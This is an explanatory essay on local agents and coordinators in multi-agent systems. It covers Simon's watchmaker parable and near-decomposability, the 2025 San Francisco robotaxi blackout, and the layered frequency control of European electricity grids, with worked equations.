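# Local agents and global coordinators in multi-agent systems

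## Local agents, coordinators and the scales they work on

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, human or artificial, whose actions affect one another. Many such systems divide their work by scale. Some members act quickly on local information, while another member, which has a less detailed view of the whole system, sets goals for each of them more slowly. Electricity grids, firms and teams of AI programs all contain versions of this arrangement, and control engineers were developing a theory of it in the 1960s.

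A *local agent* is a decision-maker that observes and acts on only part of a system. In a parcel company with forty vans, each driver is a local agent who sees one street at a time and notices details such as a double-parked lorry or a customer who does not answer the bell. A *coordinator* is a decision-maker that sees a summary of the whole system and sets goals, prices, budgets or tasks for the local agents. The company's dispatcher is a coordinator who cannot see those details but has a screen showing how late deliveries are running in each district of the city. A coordinator that is itself a language-model agent is usually called an *orchestrator*. The *collective goal* is the outcome that counts as success for the group, here parcels delivered on time across the city, as distinct from any one driver's target for the day.

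*Hierarchical Control Systems* (Findeisen, 1978) distinguishes local agents from coordinators by their access to the process being controlled. Only some of the decision units have direct access to it. The units above them define tasks and coordinate, but do not override the decisions made below.

### Notation, and three questions

Number the drivers from 1 to n. At every time step, driver i sees an observation o_i and takes an action a_i. The dispatcher receives a summary s of all the observations and, every T steps, sends each driver a setting θ_i, which may be a goal, a price, a budget or a task. In symbols:

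s = S(o_1, o_2, …, o_n)

θ_i = C_i(s), once every T steps

a_i = π_i(o_i, θ_i), at every step

Here S is the rule that produces the summary, C_i is the coordinator's rule for agent i, and π_i is agent i's own rule for acting. If a driver makes a choice every ten seconds and the dispatcher sends new settings every fifteen minutes, T is 90.

Systems that combine local agents with a coordinator differ mainly in what the agents send to the coordinator, what the coordinator sends back, and how often these exchanges happen.

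Local agents send up only the summary s, which leaves out detail. Suppose the dispatcher's screen shows the average delay in each of eight districts, with five vans to a district. An average of ten minutes may mean that all five vans are ten minutes late, or that four are on time and the fifth is fifty minutes late because it is stuck. The dispatcher cannot tell which, though the two cases call for different remedies. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes this as a trade-off, in which summaries reduce the data the upper agent has to handle but add uncertainty because they may omit a necessary detail. It recommends placing each decision where the most usable information is available with a tolerable amount of uncertainty. In this example, the driver of the stuck van should probably be the first to deal with the problem.

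A coordinator can direct local agents tightly or loosely, and the tighter the direction, the less use the system makes of what each agent can see. A driver told to deliver ninety parcels in a set order has little left to decide, while one told to cover the north-east by six has a great deal. Charging drivers for every minute at a shared loading bay is looser still, since it assigns no task.

Choosing how often the dispatcher should act is harder than it looks. A dispatcher who changes the settings once a day is relying on yesterday's traffic. But if the dispatcher sees a jam on the bridge, sends ten vans to the tunnel, and looks again before they have had time to turn round, the screen still shows a jam. The dispatcher then sends ten more vans, and half an hour later the tunnel is full and the bridge is empty. Designers guard against this with *timescale separation*, which means that the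 lower level settles before the level above it acts again.

Findeisen's worked example, the control of a set of reservoirs, shows all three answers. Water released today will not be available next month, so the controller has to plan ahead. The top layer plans a whole year, using a model that omits the small and medium reservoirs or lumps them into one. Its plan sets a target for the water in store at the end of the month. The middle layer plans the month in more detail and passes down a target for the end of the day. The bottom layer models every reservoir and sets the actual outflows. Because the targets are coarse, many detailed states can satisfy each one, and the lower layer may choose among them. Measured water levels are sent back up as the starting point for the next round of planning, daily for the middle layer and less often for the top. Without these measurements, every target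 for the year would depend on the accuracy of a model run on the first day.

Findeisen added that the layers would make little sense without the simplified models. A top layer with the full model would already have computed every outflow, and the layers below would only repeat the calculation. He thought that, except in rather academic examples, one could decide only case by case how many layers to have and how far ahead each should look.

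### Why not one controller?

With enough cameras and a good radio link, the company could drop the division of labour and let one computer drive all forty vans. *A Layered Approach to Distributed Manufacturing*, Leitão and Restivo's review of ways to control factories, credits a single decision node with better optimisation because only that node has information about the whole system.

Controlling every van from one office computer is difficult mostly because of scale. A pedestrian can step into the road before video reaches the office and a command comes back. If each of forty vans has ten possible next stops, there are 10^40 combinations, and even a planner that skips nearly all of them has more to do with every van that joins. Findeisen's reasons for dividing control include the limited capacity of any one decision-maker, and the cost, delay and distortion of sending information over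 a distance. He also mentions privacy of information, which better radios would not solve because some subsystems do not pass on everything they know. If the central computer stops, every van stops too. The company can install another, but Horling and Lesser point out that the information concentrated in the old one may be costly to restore.

A centre can also fail by becoming overloaded, even if nothing in it breaks. If each of the forty drivers calls the dispatcher once an hour and a call takes a minute, the dispatcher is busy for forty minutes of the hour. If a problem makes every driver call three times an hour, two hours' worth of calls arrive every hour, and the queue grows for as long as the problem lasts.

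Something similar happened to a real fleet on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car will occasionally ask for a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the slow responses added to the congestion. After a public hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded that at least three of the vehicles directly hindered emergency services, that one ambulance was delayed by forty minutes, and that firefighters on their way to two fires found the road blocked. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company announced a software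 change within days. The centre only had to confirm decisions for cars that otherwise drove themselves, but it fell behind because a single event made many cars unsure at the same moment.

### Why not only drivers?

The same blackout also shows what goes wrong with too little coordination. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Each car may have had a good reason to stay still, but to clear the jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

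Without a dispatcher, the parcel company has smaller coordination problems every morning. Six vans reach the depot's two loading bays at eight, because eight is the best time for each of them. Two drivers with parcels for the same block of flats both make the trip. A parcel that falls between two rounds stays on the shelf because nobody is responsible for the deliveries as a whole, and both drivers can truthfully report that they finished their rounds.

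None of this proves that every group needs a coordinator. Findeisen claims only that purely decentralised control may perform badly if the connections inside the system are intensive. If each van had its own bay and its own district, and shared no customers with the others, a dispatcher would add very little.

### Four ways to place authority

If a burst water main closes a street that six vans need, what happens next depends on who is allowed to make which decisions.

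In a *centralised* company, one decision-maker holds all the authority. The office computer recalculates every route and sends new directions to every van. According to Leitão and Restivo, the drawbacks of this form include slow replies, poor tolerance of faults, and the need for deep changes to the system whenever the company extends it.

A *hierarchical* company has a fixed chain of command. The driver reports the closure to a district supervisor, who reassigns stops among the district's vans and goes to the dispatcher only if the problem is larger than the district. Without supervisors, forty drivers report to one dispatcher, who may be overwhelmed, but four ranks of supervisors would delay the news. Horling and Lesser describe systems in which an overloaded software agent, unlike a person, can copy itself and hand over part of its work, though the results may then have to travel one more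 step.

A *heterarchical* company has no dispatcher, and the drivers bargain as peers. The standard procedure is the contract net protocol, in which a driver who cannot reach some stops announces them, other drivers who have room make offers, and the first driver picks one. New vans can join easily, and the drivers respond quickly to a closed street. But Leitão and Restivo call the bargaining myopic, since the bids ignore the other bidders' situation and the tasks that will follow. For example, the only refrigerated van might accept a load of books five minutes before somebody needs it for vaccines. According to *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control*, the company also loses the optimal loading that a central planner could compute and a central record of where everything is.

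The *holonic* form takes its name from Arthur Koestler's word "holon", which means something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. The five vans of a district form one unit, which is itself part of the city fleet. The unit deals with the closed street among its own members and passes up only what it cannot solve. In the version that Leitão and Restivo describe, central units give advice, such as a schedule, which local units follow in normal running and ignore during a disturbance. Horling and Lesser say that a holon's autonomy can vary, but it cannot be complete, which would leave an unorganised group, or absent, which would produce a strict hierarchy. They also report that a requester who does not know how a unit will do a job will find it hard to predict how the whole system performs. The switch between following advice and ignoring it also seems easy to get wrong, because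 somebody has to decide that a disturbance has begun, and a unit that prefers its own judgement has a reason to declare one so that it can ignore the advice.

These claims about strengths and weaknesses come largely from design experience, and the surveys do not quite agree. Leitão and Restivo list robustness among the merits of hierarchy, while Horling and Lesser warn that a hierarchy can be rigid and fragile. They may disagree partly because they are comparing hierarchy with different things, since a chain of command seems robust next to a single computer but fragile next to forty drivers who can all make deals. Horling and Lesser report general agreement that no one form suits every situation. Controlled experiments are needed to determine how large the differences are.

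### Three things called hierarchy

So far, "hierarchy" has had its everyday meaning of a chain of command. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, uses the word more broadly, for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not anyone is in charge. For example, organs are made of tissues, which are made of cells, and a book is made of chapters, which are made of paragraphs. Simon keeps the term "formal hierarchy" for bosses and subordinates, and remarks that even in human organisations it exists only on paper, because people deal with one another in many ways that the chart omits. The number of subordinates who report to one boss is the boss's *span of control*. Simon is most interested in a property that nested systems often have, *near-decomposability*, which means that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

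Control engineers often use "hierarchy" to mean an arrangement of fast and slow layers, like the one that runs the reservoirs. Nesting, authority and differences in speed are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together, but each can occur alone. A driver who plans the morning's route and then steers from second to second has a slow layer and a fast one, but no supervisor. A supervisor who sits in the passenger seat and calls out every turn has authority over the driver but works at the same speed. Vans grouped by district on a map are nested even if the grouping doesn't affect who gives orders. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) treats control, time horizon and information flow as separate dimensions of a design.

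The distinction matters in practice. If a company's dispatcher is overwhelmed by calls, redrawing the district map will not help as long as all forty drivers still call the same number. Similarly, adding a layer of supervisors will not produce longer-term planning if they spend the day reacting to the same events as the drivers.

### How a group loses its goal

A collective goal is stable if the group keeps serving it as traffic, staff and settings change. The settings may have to change to keep the goal stable. A dispatcher who never changed θ_i would lose the goal by the first rush hour. *Goal drift* is a steadily widening gap between the goal a system was given and the goal its behaviour serves. It can happen in at least three ways.

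One problem is that instructions can be distorted on the way down. Suppose the office wants insulin at a clinic before noon. The dispatcher tells the district supervisor that the clinic has priority, and the supervisor, who knows that the clinic is in the north, tells the driver to start in the north. The driver starts with a bakery there and reaches the clinic at one. The driver could not have caught the mistake, because nobody had mentioned insulin. *Control loss* is the part of a superior's intention that disappears between ranks in this way. *Control and Coordination in Hierarchical Systems* (Findeisen, Bailey and colleagues, 1980) describes layered systems in which the lower level may not know the criterion behind its targets. This is a large part of why layers save effort, since a driver need not understand the whole city, but it also means that the driver cannot tell when a target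 has stopped making sense.

A group can also miss its goal when every message arrives intact. Suppose each driver has a target of twenty stops an hour, and some find they can reach it by leaving a "sorry we missed you" card at the street door instead of climbing to the fifth floor. The drivers hit their targets, but the parcels go back to the depot, because the local target was a bad stand-in for the collective goal. Any system that splits one overall goal into local ones runs this risk. This split is the defining feature of what Findeisen and colleagues call multilevel control, in which the coordinator's role is to make the local goals serve the overall one.

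The coordinator's own goal may change as well. A dispatcher whom managers judge by the on-time figure may start to care about the figure itself, and keep awkward addresses off the day's schedule so that they never count as late. The figure then looks very good. Findeisen's model cannot represent this change, because he defines the coordinator by its aim of achieving the overall goal. The drivers would not easily notice it either, because each of them sees only one street and one θ_i, and the new settings look much like the old ones.

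## Simon's two watchmakers and why complex systems have levels

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, wanted to know why so many complex systems, including many that nobody planned, have parts that contain smaller parts. He answered with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus.

Tempus and Hora both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. When he answers a call, only the unit he is assembling falls apart. Hora prospers, while Tempus becomes poorer and finally loses his shop.

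### What an interruption costs

Suppose that the telephone rings 1% of the time while a watchmaker is adding a part. Let E_n be the average number of additions, wasted ones included, that he needs to finish a run of n parts with no stable stage on the way. He must first get to n − 1 parts, which takes E_(n−1) additions on average, and then try to add one more. One time in a hundred that last attempt fails, and he has the whole run to do again:

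E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + 0.01 E_n

Starting from E_0 = 0, the solution is

E_n = (0.99^(−n) − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, n is 1,000, so he needs 2,316,257 additions per watch. Hora needs only 10.57 additions for a run of ten, but he must complete 111 runs: a hundred small subassemblies, ten larger units and the watch itself. His total is 1,174 additions, so Tempus does about 1,973 times as much work per watch. *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper (Saltzer, 1996), a set of teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the same figures.

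Simon's own estimate was about 4,000, the product of three ratios. The first is 1/111, because Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus. The second is 20, because Tempus loses about 100 additions at each interruption and Hora loses about 5. The third is about 20,000, because Tempus needs that many times more attempts per completed assembly. He hardly ever gets through 1,000 parts without a call, while Hora gets through ten parts nine times out of ten.

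Simon applied the 5 to every attempt, but it is reasonable only for attempts that a call interrupts. Most of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes all ten additions. His average attempt takes about 9.6, so using 5 leaves out nearly half of his work. Saltzer explains that Simon should have calculated the work lost per assembly, not per interruption. He credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error, and thinks it a tribute to Simon's intuition that the answer was off by only a factor of two.

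A different interruption rate matters far more than Simon's slip. The same formula gives these results:

| Chance of a call at each addition | Additions for Tempus | Additions for Hora | Tempus's work divided by Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

If the telephone never rang, Hora would be the slower watchmaker, because he needs 110 extra steps to join his subassemblies. The parable therefore supports levels only where failures are common and a failure destroys whatever is unfinished.

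Simon used the story to make a claim about growth, and did not take the number 4,000 seriously as a measure of biology. If stable forms exist at every level, and many of them can form side by side, the time to produce a complex system depends on the number of levels rather than the number of parts. With groups of ten, a system of 1,000 parts has three levels and a system of a million parts has six. He then used this argument to explain why people see nested forms in nature. Of all the possible complex forms, he argued, nested ones are those that have had time to evolve.

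### Four rooms and two thermometers

Simon used the watchmakers to explain how a nested system might come into being, and a building to explain how one behaves afterwards. The building's outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms are fairly well insulated from one another, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle and from room to room. After a few hours, the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at one temperature.

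A smaller version with four rooms shows the mathematics. Rooms a1 and a2 form one pair, and rooms b1 and b2 form the other. Heat passes between the two rooms of a pair at rate 1, and between each room and its counterpart in the other pair at rate 0.01. Using the same letters for the temperatures:

da1/dt = (a2 − a1) + 0.01 (b1 − a1)

da2/dt = (a1 − a2) + 0.01 (b2 − a2)

db1/dt = (b2 − b1) + 0.01 (a1 − b1)

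db2/dt = (b1 − b2) + 0.01 (a2 − b2)

Let A be the average temperature of the first pair and B that of the second. Adding the first two equations and halving the result cancels the heat that a1 and a2 exchange with each other, which leaves

dA/dt = 0.01 (B − A)

The second pair obeys the mirror image of this equation, so the difference between the pairs, A − B, decays at rate 0.02. (A difference that decays at rate r shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt).) Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference inside a pair:

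d(a1 − a2)/dt = −2 (a1 − a2) − 0.01 [(a1 − a2) − (b1 − b2)]

If both pairs begin with the same internal difference, the bracket is zero and the difference decays at rate 2. If the internal differences are equal and opposite, the rate is 2.02. Any other start is a mixture of these cases.

Suppose time is in hours and the rooms begin at 26, 18, 14 and 10 degrees. The first two rooms average 22 degrees and the last two average 12. After two hours, the rooms within each pair are less than 0.2 degrees apart, but the pair averages still differ by 9.6 degrees. It takes about a hundred hours for that difference to fall to 1.4 degrees.

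A coordinator who manages the heating and checks the building every five hours would learn almost nothing more from four thermometers than from two, because each pair has settled by then. The two averages are also enough to predict what the pairs will do next, since the equation for A contains only A and B. In a building with a hundred rooms of fifty cubicles each, the coordinator would need a hundred readings instead of 5,000 for the same reason. The walls create the kind of gap between fast and slow processes that control engineers create on purpose through timescale separation.

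Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, established the general result, known as the Simon–Ando theorem. It covers systems whose parts fall into groups, with strong links inside each group and very weak links between groups. Such a system behaves approximately like a set of independent groups plus one small system with one variable per group. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes this behaviour as two stages of convergence, a short one inside the groups and a longer one across them. Simon explained in ordinary language that each group behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only through aggregates such as an average temperature.

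In the four-room example, the averages follow their equation exactly from the start because each room has an equally weak link to a counterpart in the other pair. Most systems lack this symmetry. If only a1 and b1 shared a wall, the heat flowing between the pairs would depend on the temperatures of those two rooms, and a coordinator could rely on the averages only after the rooms within each pair had reached nearly the same temperature.

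The links between pairs also have to be weak enough. If the rate between pairs were 0.5 instead of 0.01, differences inside a pair would decay at rate 2 or 3 and the difference between pairs at rate 1. The pairs would hardly have settled before the building as a whole had changed, so there would be no good time to replace four readings with two. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups, among other properties. A designer can therefore calculate how large a summary's error will be, at least for systems that fit the model.

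This explains when the parcel dispatcher, who sees only the average delay in each district, can rely on that average. An average of ten minutes is a good summary if drivers take over one another's stops, because lateness then spreads across the five vans as heat spreads between two rooms. If each driver keeps to a fixed round, one van can stay fifty minutes late all day, and checking the average less often will not make it more informative.

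### Do stable parts exist outside the workshop?

A watch suits Simon's argument because a watchmaker can choose to build it from separable parts. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), a philosophical review of the comparison between brains and computers, objects that Simon's argument about natural systems rests on an analogy with human manufacture. Engineers build devices from self-contained modules, but it does not follow that a brain has them.

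Simon's theory needs no watchmaker, because the combinations can form at random. Stable ones last long enough to become material for larger ones, and this alone gives the process a direction. But the theory still assumes that stable intermediate stages existed. This assumption is easy to accept in chemistry, since a water molecule holds together without help. It is much less clear that the regions of a brain ever held together on their own.

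Simon's example of a safe shows the same requirement more simply. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief will need only about 500. The click preserves partial success, as a stable subassembly does for Hora. But this works only because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials. If moving one dial changed the correct setting of its neighbour, a dial that had clicked into place could soon be wrong again.

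Simon also offered the many nested systems in nature as evidence, but he admitted that these examples could be a biased sample, because people might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without levels. Saltzer names the weather as a possible example of such a system. Meteorologists model it in levels to make the calculation manageable, not because the weather is really built that way.

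Simon and Saltzer also disagree about society. Simon expected a chart of who talks to whom to show clear clusters, and counted this in favour of nesting. Saltzer lists a chart of who knows whom among everyone on Earth as a system without a hierarchy, and complains that Simon "manages to see hierarchy everywhere". Saltzer has a point, because Simon's definition is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. It includes a diamond, as a very flat hierarchy, and even a simple chain of nylon, as a hierarchy with a span of one.

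### Cutting in the wrong place

Weak links between groups are a separate requirement that stable parts do not guarantee. Simon had a physical reason to expect them in many cases. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and once they have used these up by joining into molecules, only weaker forces act between the molecules. He saw a similar limit in people, who can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with everybody.

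The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, agrees that complex systems need levels but finds near-decomposability a little optimistic. Some connections cut across the levels, and because these connections are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in general. He suggests that complex systems may be both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

The San Francisco blackout fits his worry fairly well. On an ordinary day, one driverless taxi's request for a confirmation check barely affects another's, but during the blackout each request lengthened the wait for the rest. A designer who had measured the links between taxis before the blackout would have found them weak. The Simon–Ando result doesn't address this problem, because its proof assumes that the strengths of the links stay fixed.

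Simon noted an exception in economics. Most prices depend mainly on a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly every industry, so his picture of separate blocks needs adjusting. The parcel company's loading bays are a similar exception, because district boundaries don't separate vans that all need the same bay at eight o'clock.

Even when a system has weak links, the designer has to find them. In the building with four rooms, suppose the coordinator had wrongly paired a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. After two hours, one half of the building is near 22 degrees and the other near 12, but each pair contains one warm room and one cold room, so both pairs average about 17. The coordinator would conclude that the building was at an even temperature and leave the heating unchanged.

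Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated people trying to improve a complex system that they had divided into modules. They found that dividing the system too finely has destabilising effects. In a laptop, for example, one team might redesign the battery while another redesigns the case around the old battery, so each team's improvement spoils the other's. But people who divide the system too little search less widely for alternatives and may settle too early on an inferior design.

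This adds to the watchmaker story rather than contradicting it, because the story assumes Hora already knows which ten parts belong together. Saltzer warns that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. A defender of Simon could reply that the boundaries can be measured by recording who deals with whom and grouping those who deal with each other most. That is good advice for reorganising an existing firm, but it is less useful for a new job, which has no record of past dealings. Some tasks may also not divide well anywhere.

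### Parts within parts do not need a boss

A system that passes both tests, with stable parts and weak links in the right places, still may not need a coordinator. The four rooms reach a common temperature without one. A coordinator becomes useful only if people want a different result, such as 22 degrees in one pair of rooms and 16 in the other. Near-decomposability then makes the coordinator's job easy, because it needs only a few averages.

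Simon's nested systems need nobody in charge, but readers have readily associated them with managers and subordinates. In the discussion below Foss's *Simon on Hierarchy* (2006), the management scholar Joe Mahoney points out that Simon's paper leaves open whether markets or authority should coordinate the subsystems. He recalls that the economist Roy Radner later asked whether hierarchy in Simon's sense requires hierarchy in the sense of authority. The parable cannot settle this, because ten independent workshops could sell subassemblies to an eleventh and an interruption would still undo the assembly of only a few parts.

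Philip Agre, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned the paper on different grounds in 2003. In Foss's summary, Agre read Simon as arguing against general systems theory, a movement that looked for laws common to all systems and, according to Agre, tried to place self-organisation above hierarchy. Agre also thought that the patterns Simon saw owed much to the outlook of the early 1960s, when confidence in large organisations and their planners was high. Foss calls this outlook "McNamaraism", after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary of the time.

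Simon's text partly supports Agre. Simon opens with general systems theory and doubts that very different systems will have much in common, but he also calls the movement's goal laudable and says that his own earlier critique was perhaps too sceptical. The origins of an argument do not affect whether it is sound, and the figures for Hora and Tempus would be the same in any decade. Agre's history is more useful for explaining why a paper about nested parts could so easily be mistaken for a defence of management.

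*Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies*, an essay on the origin of life, gives one account of what a system of nested parts needs to have control. Before life, molecules simply obeyed the laws of physics. To count as alive, a collection of matter must also exert some collective control over its individual molecules. The essay treats this integrating function as the mark of hierarchical control. On that view, a crystal has levels but lacks the control found in a cell.

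An observer may find it hard to tell whether a system is centrally controlled. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, notes that examples of self-organisation have cast doubt on the intuitive contrast between a system that directs its parts towards its own goals and a collection of parts that each act on their own. Many philosophers and scientists now presume that central control is only apparent. Orderly behaviour at several levels is therefore poor evidence of central control.

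There are still good reasons for authority, but they come from outside the parable. Saltzer gives the example of a computer at MIT called ginger.lcs.mit.edu. The name has levels because every machine on the internet needs a different name, and one office could not name hundreds of millions of them. A central office created "edu" and handed responsibility for the names inside it to somebody else, who created "mit" and did the same. Saltzer calls this use of hierarchy delegation, as distinct from stability, which the watchmakers needed because they were interrupted. Delegation requires authority, since someone must have the right to decide who controls each name, but that authority can be so narrow that the person who manages "edu" never needs to know about ginger.

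## Three layers of control in the electricity grid

A change to the names under "edu" hardly affects the rest of the internet, so the people in charge of different parts can work separately. Operators of an electricity grid cannot, because their generators all turn in step. When a power station fails in Portugal, machines in Poland slow down within seconds. In the Simon–Ando result, weak links between groups separate fast processes from slow ones, but grid engineers have to build that separation into their controls.

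Generators produce alternating current, and the grid's *frequency* is the number of cycles the current completes each second, which is 50 (written 50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency depends on how fast the generators turn. *Load-Frequency Control and Performance* (2004), part of the operating handbook of UCTE, then continental Europe's association of grid operators, explains why it changes. A grid can store very little electricity directly, so power stations must generate it as customers use it. If customers suddenly use more, the missing energy comes at first from the motion of the spinning machines, which slow down. If customers use less, the machines speed up.

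Operators tolerate small deviations in frequency, but a large drop can cause a further drop. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. At 47.5 Hz, power stations disconnect because running any slower could damage their turbine blades, and each disconnection worsens the power shortage.

### What each layer does

The fastest layer is *droop control*. A controller at each generator measures the frequency and raises the generator's output when the frequency falls. The droop s is the relative change in frequency divided by the relative change in output:

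s = −(Δf / f_n) / (ΔP / P_n)

Here f_n is the rated frequency and P_n is the generator's rated power. If the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz, which is 0.4% of 50 Hz, a 500 MW generator with a droop of 5% raises its output by 8% of P_n, or 40 MW. It needs no instructions, because every generator can detect the shortage by measuring the frequency at its own terminals.

Droop control stops the frequency from falling further but does not return it to 50 Hz, because the generator supplies the extra 40 MW only while the frequency stays 0.2 Hz low. UCTE designed this layer to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so that all the necessary power arrives within 30 seconds and the frequency settles within 0.2 Hz of its target.

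*Secondary control* then brings the frequency back. Each area of the grid, often a country, has one secondary controller, which measures the frequency and the power flowing over the lines to neighbouring areas. It sends new output targets to selected generators.

*Economic dispatch* works over longer periods. Dispatchers decide which power stations should run, and at what level, to meet the expected demand cheaply. UCTE placed this task within "tertiary control", together with refilling the reserves that secondary control has used up.

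| Layer | Usual time | What it measures | What it sends | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droop control at a generator | Seconds | Frequency | No messages; it changes its own generator's output | The return to 50 Hz |
| Secondary control of an area | About 30 seconds to 15 minutes | Frequency, and flows to and from neighbours | Output targets for selected generators | Droop responses, and other areas' shortages |
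| Dispatch | 15 minutes and longer | Costs, forecasts and remaining reserves | Schedules, and orders to start or stop | Second-by-second corrections |

UCTE had an even slower layer to correct clocks that keep time by counting the grid's cycles. These clocks fall behind if the frequency averages slightly below 50 Hz. A control centre at Laufenburg in Switzerland tracked the error and, when necessary, had every area aim for 50.01 or 49.99 Hz for a whole day. A day at 50.01 Hz moves the clocks forward by about 17 seconds. The centre only had to change the target frequency and did not need to know which power stations were running.

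### Which area should act?

Suppose areas A and B share a 50 Hz grid and have agreed to exchange no power. For every 1 Hz that the frequency falls, droop control adds 3,000 MW in A and 2,000 MW in B. (Real figures also include a small drop in consumption as motors slow down.) A power station in A then fails, and A loses 1,000 MW of generation.

The two areas together add 5,000 MW for each hertz the frequency falls, so it settles 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 Hz lower, at 49.8 Hz. Generators in A supply 600 MW of the missing power, and generators in B supply the other 400 MW, which flows across the border.

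Both areas now measure the same low frequency, though only A has a shortage. To tell the difference, each area calculates its *area control error*, or ACE:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) + K (f − 50)

K is the area's *frequency bias*, the amount of power that its droop control should add per hertz. Net exports are positive and net imports negative. For A, which is importing 400 MW that it had not planned to import:

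ACE_A = −400 + 3,000 × (−0.2) = −1,000 MW

For B, which is exporting 400 MW more than planned:

ACE_B = 400 + 2,000 × (−0.2) = 0 MW

B's extra export is exactly the help that its droop control should be giving at 49.8 Hz, so B's secondary controller does nothing. A's controller has found the whole of the missing 1,000 MW, and orders A's generators to replace it. As they do so, B's help fades without anybody withdrawing it:

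| Stage | Frequency | Flow from B to A | ACE in A | ACE in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 50.0 Hz | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| After the droop response | 49.8 Hz | 400 MW | −1,000 MW | 0 MW |
| A has replaced 500 MW | 49.9 Hz | 200 MW | −500 MW | 0 MW |
| A has replaced 1,000 MW | 50.0 Hz | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

The secondary controllers need both measurements. If B's controller used only the border flow, it would treat the 400 MW as an error and cut B's output, and the frequency would fall towards 49.67 Hz until A acted. If both controllers used only the frequency and worked equally fast, each area would add 500 MW. The frequency would return to 50 Hz, but B would keep exporting an unscheduled 500 MW to A.

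The method depends on a good value of K. If B's controller used 1,500 instead of 2,000, its ACE would be +100 MW, and B would withdraw some of its help while A still needed it. With 2,500, B would add 100 MW more than necessary. UCTE considered the second mistake safer and allowed areas to set K slightly high. It also advised them not to adjust K each time generators connected or disconnected, since uncoordinated adjustments could cause larger discrepancies than keeping K constant.

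Once A has recovered, its fast-reacting power stations have 1,000 MW less in reserve, so A's dispatcher starts another station. As the new station adds power, A begins to export slightly more than planned and its ACE turns positive. The secondary controller responds by turning the fast stations down again, which restores their reserve without the dispatcher sending the controller a message.

### Why the layers need different speeds

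If a secondary controller acts before the turbines have responded to its last command, it will request too much power, just as the parcel dispatcher sent too many vans to the tunnel. The frequency then overshoots, and the controller commands a cut that is also too large.

A simple model of a single area shows how slow the secondary layer has to be. Let x be the frequency's deviation from 50 Hz, d the power lost, g the extra power from the turbines, and r the secondary controller's order:

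M dx/dt = g − d

T dg/dt = −λx + r − g

dr/dt = −λx / τ

M measures how strongly the spinning machines resist a change in speed, and λ is the droop response in megawatts per hertz. T is the time the turbines take to respond to an order, and τ is the time over which the secondary controller builds one up. Trying solutions in which x is proportional to e^(st) gives

M T s³ + M s² + λ s + λ/τ = 0

A standard test for equations of this kind, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, says that disturbances die away if and only if M × λ is greater than M T × λ/τ. That simplifies to

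τ > T

The secondary layer has to be slower than the turbines, whatever the values of M and λ. If the turbines take 5 seconds to respond and τ is 50 seconds, the frequency settles at 50 Hz. If τ is also 5 seconds, the frequency swings up and down indefinitely, and at 3 seconds the swings grow. Real grids need a wider margin because measuring flows and sending orders takes time, which the model leaves out. UCTE warned that secondary control could destabilise the grid if its immediate reaction was too strong, and that hydroelectric plants in particular might set off oscillations with a period of 3 to 5 seconds.

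Dispatch can disturb the faster layers too. Trading schedules change on the hour, and if every area switched its exports at that instant, the frequency would jump even though no equipment had failed. UCTE required areas to spread each change over ten minutes, starting five minutes before the hour.

This caution makes the secondary layer slower to act. Until it does, the grid runs off its target with some of its droop reserve already in use, so less is available if a second failure occurs.

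### A coordinator that changes the problem

Western Europe's grid operators had a written rule on load-frequency control by 1955, before anyone had a general theory of hierarchical control. Mesarović, Macko and Takahara published one in *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems* (1970), which IEEE's *Multilevel systems* describes as still the conceptual basis for hierarchical control in power systems and industrial automation. They had presented the central argument in Warsaw in a paper printed in IFAC's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969), the proceedings of an international congress of control engineers.

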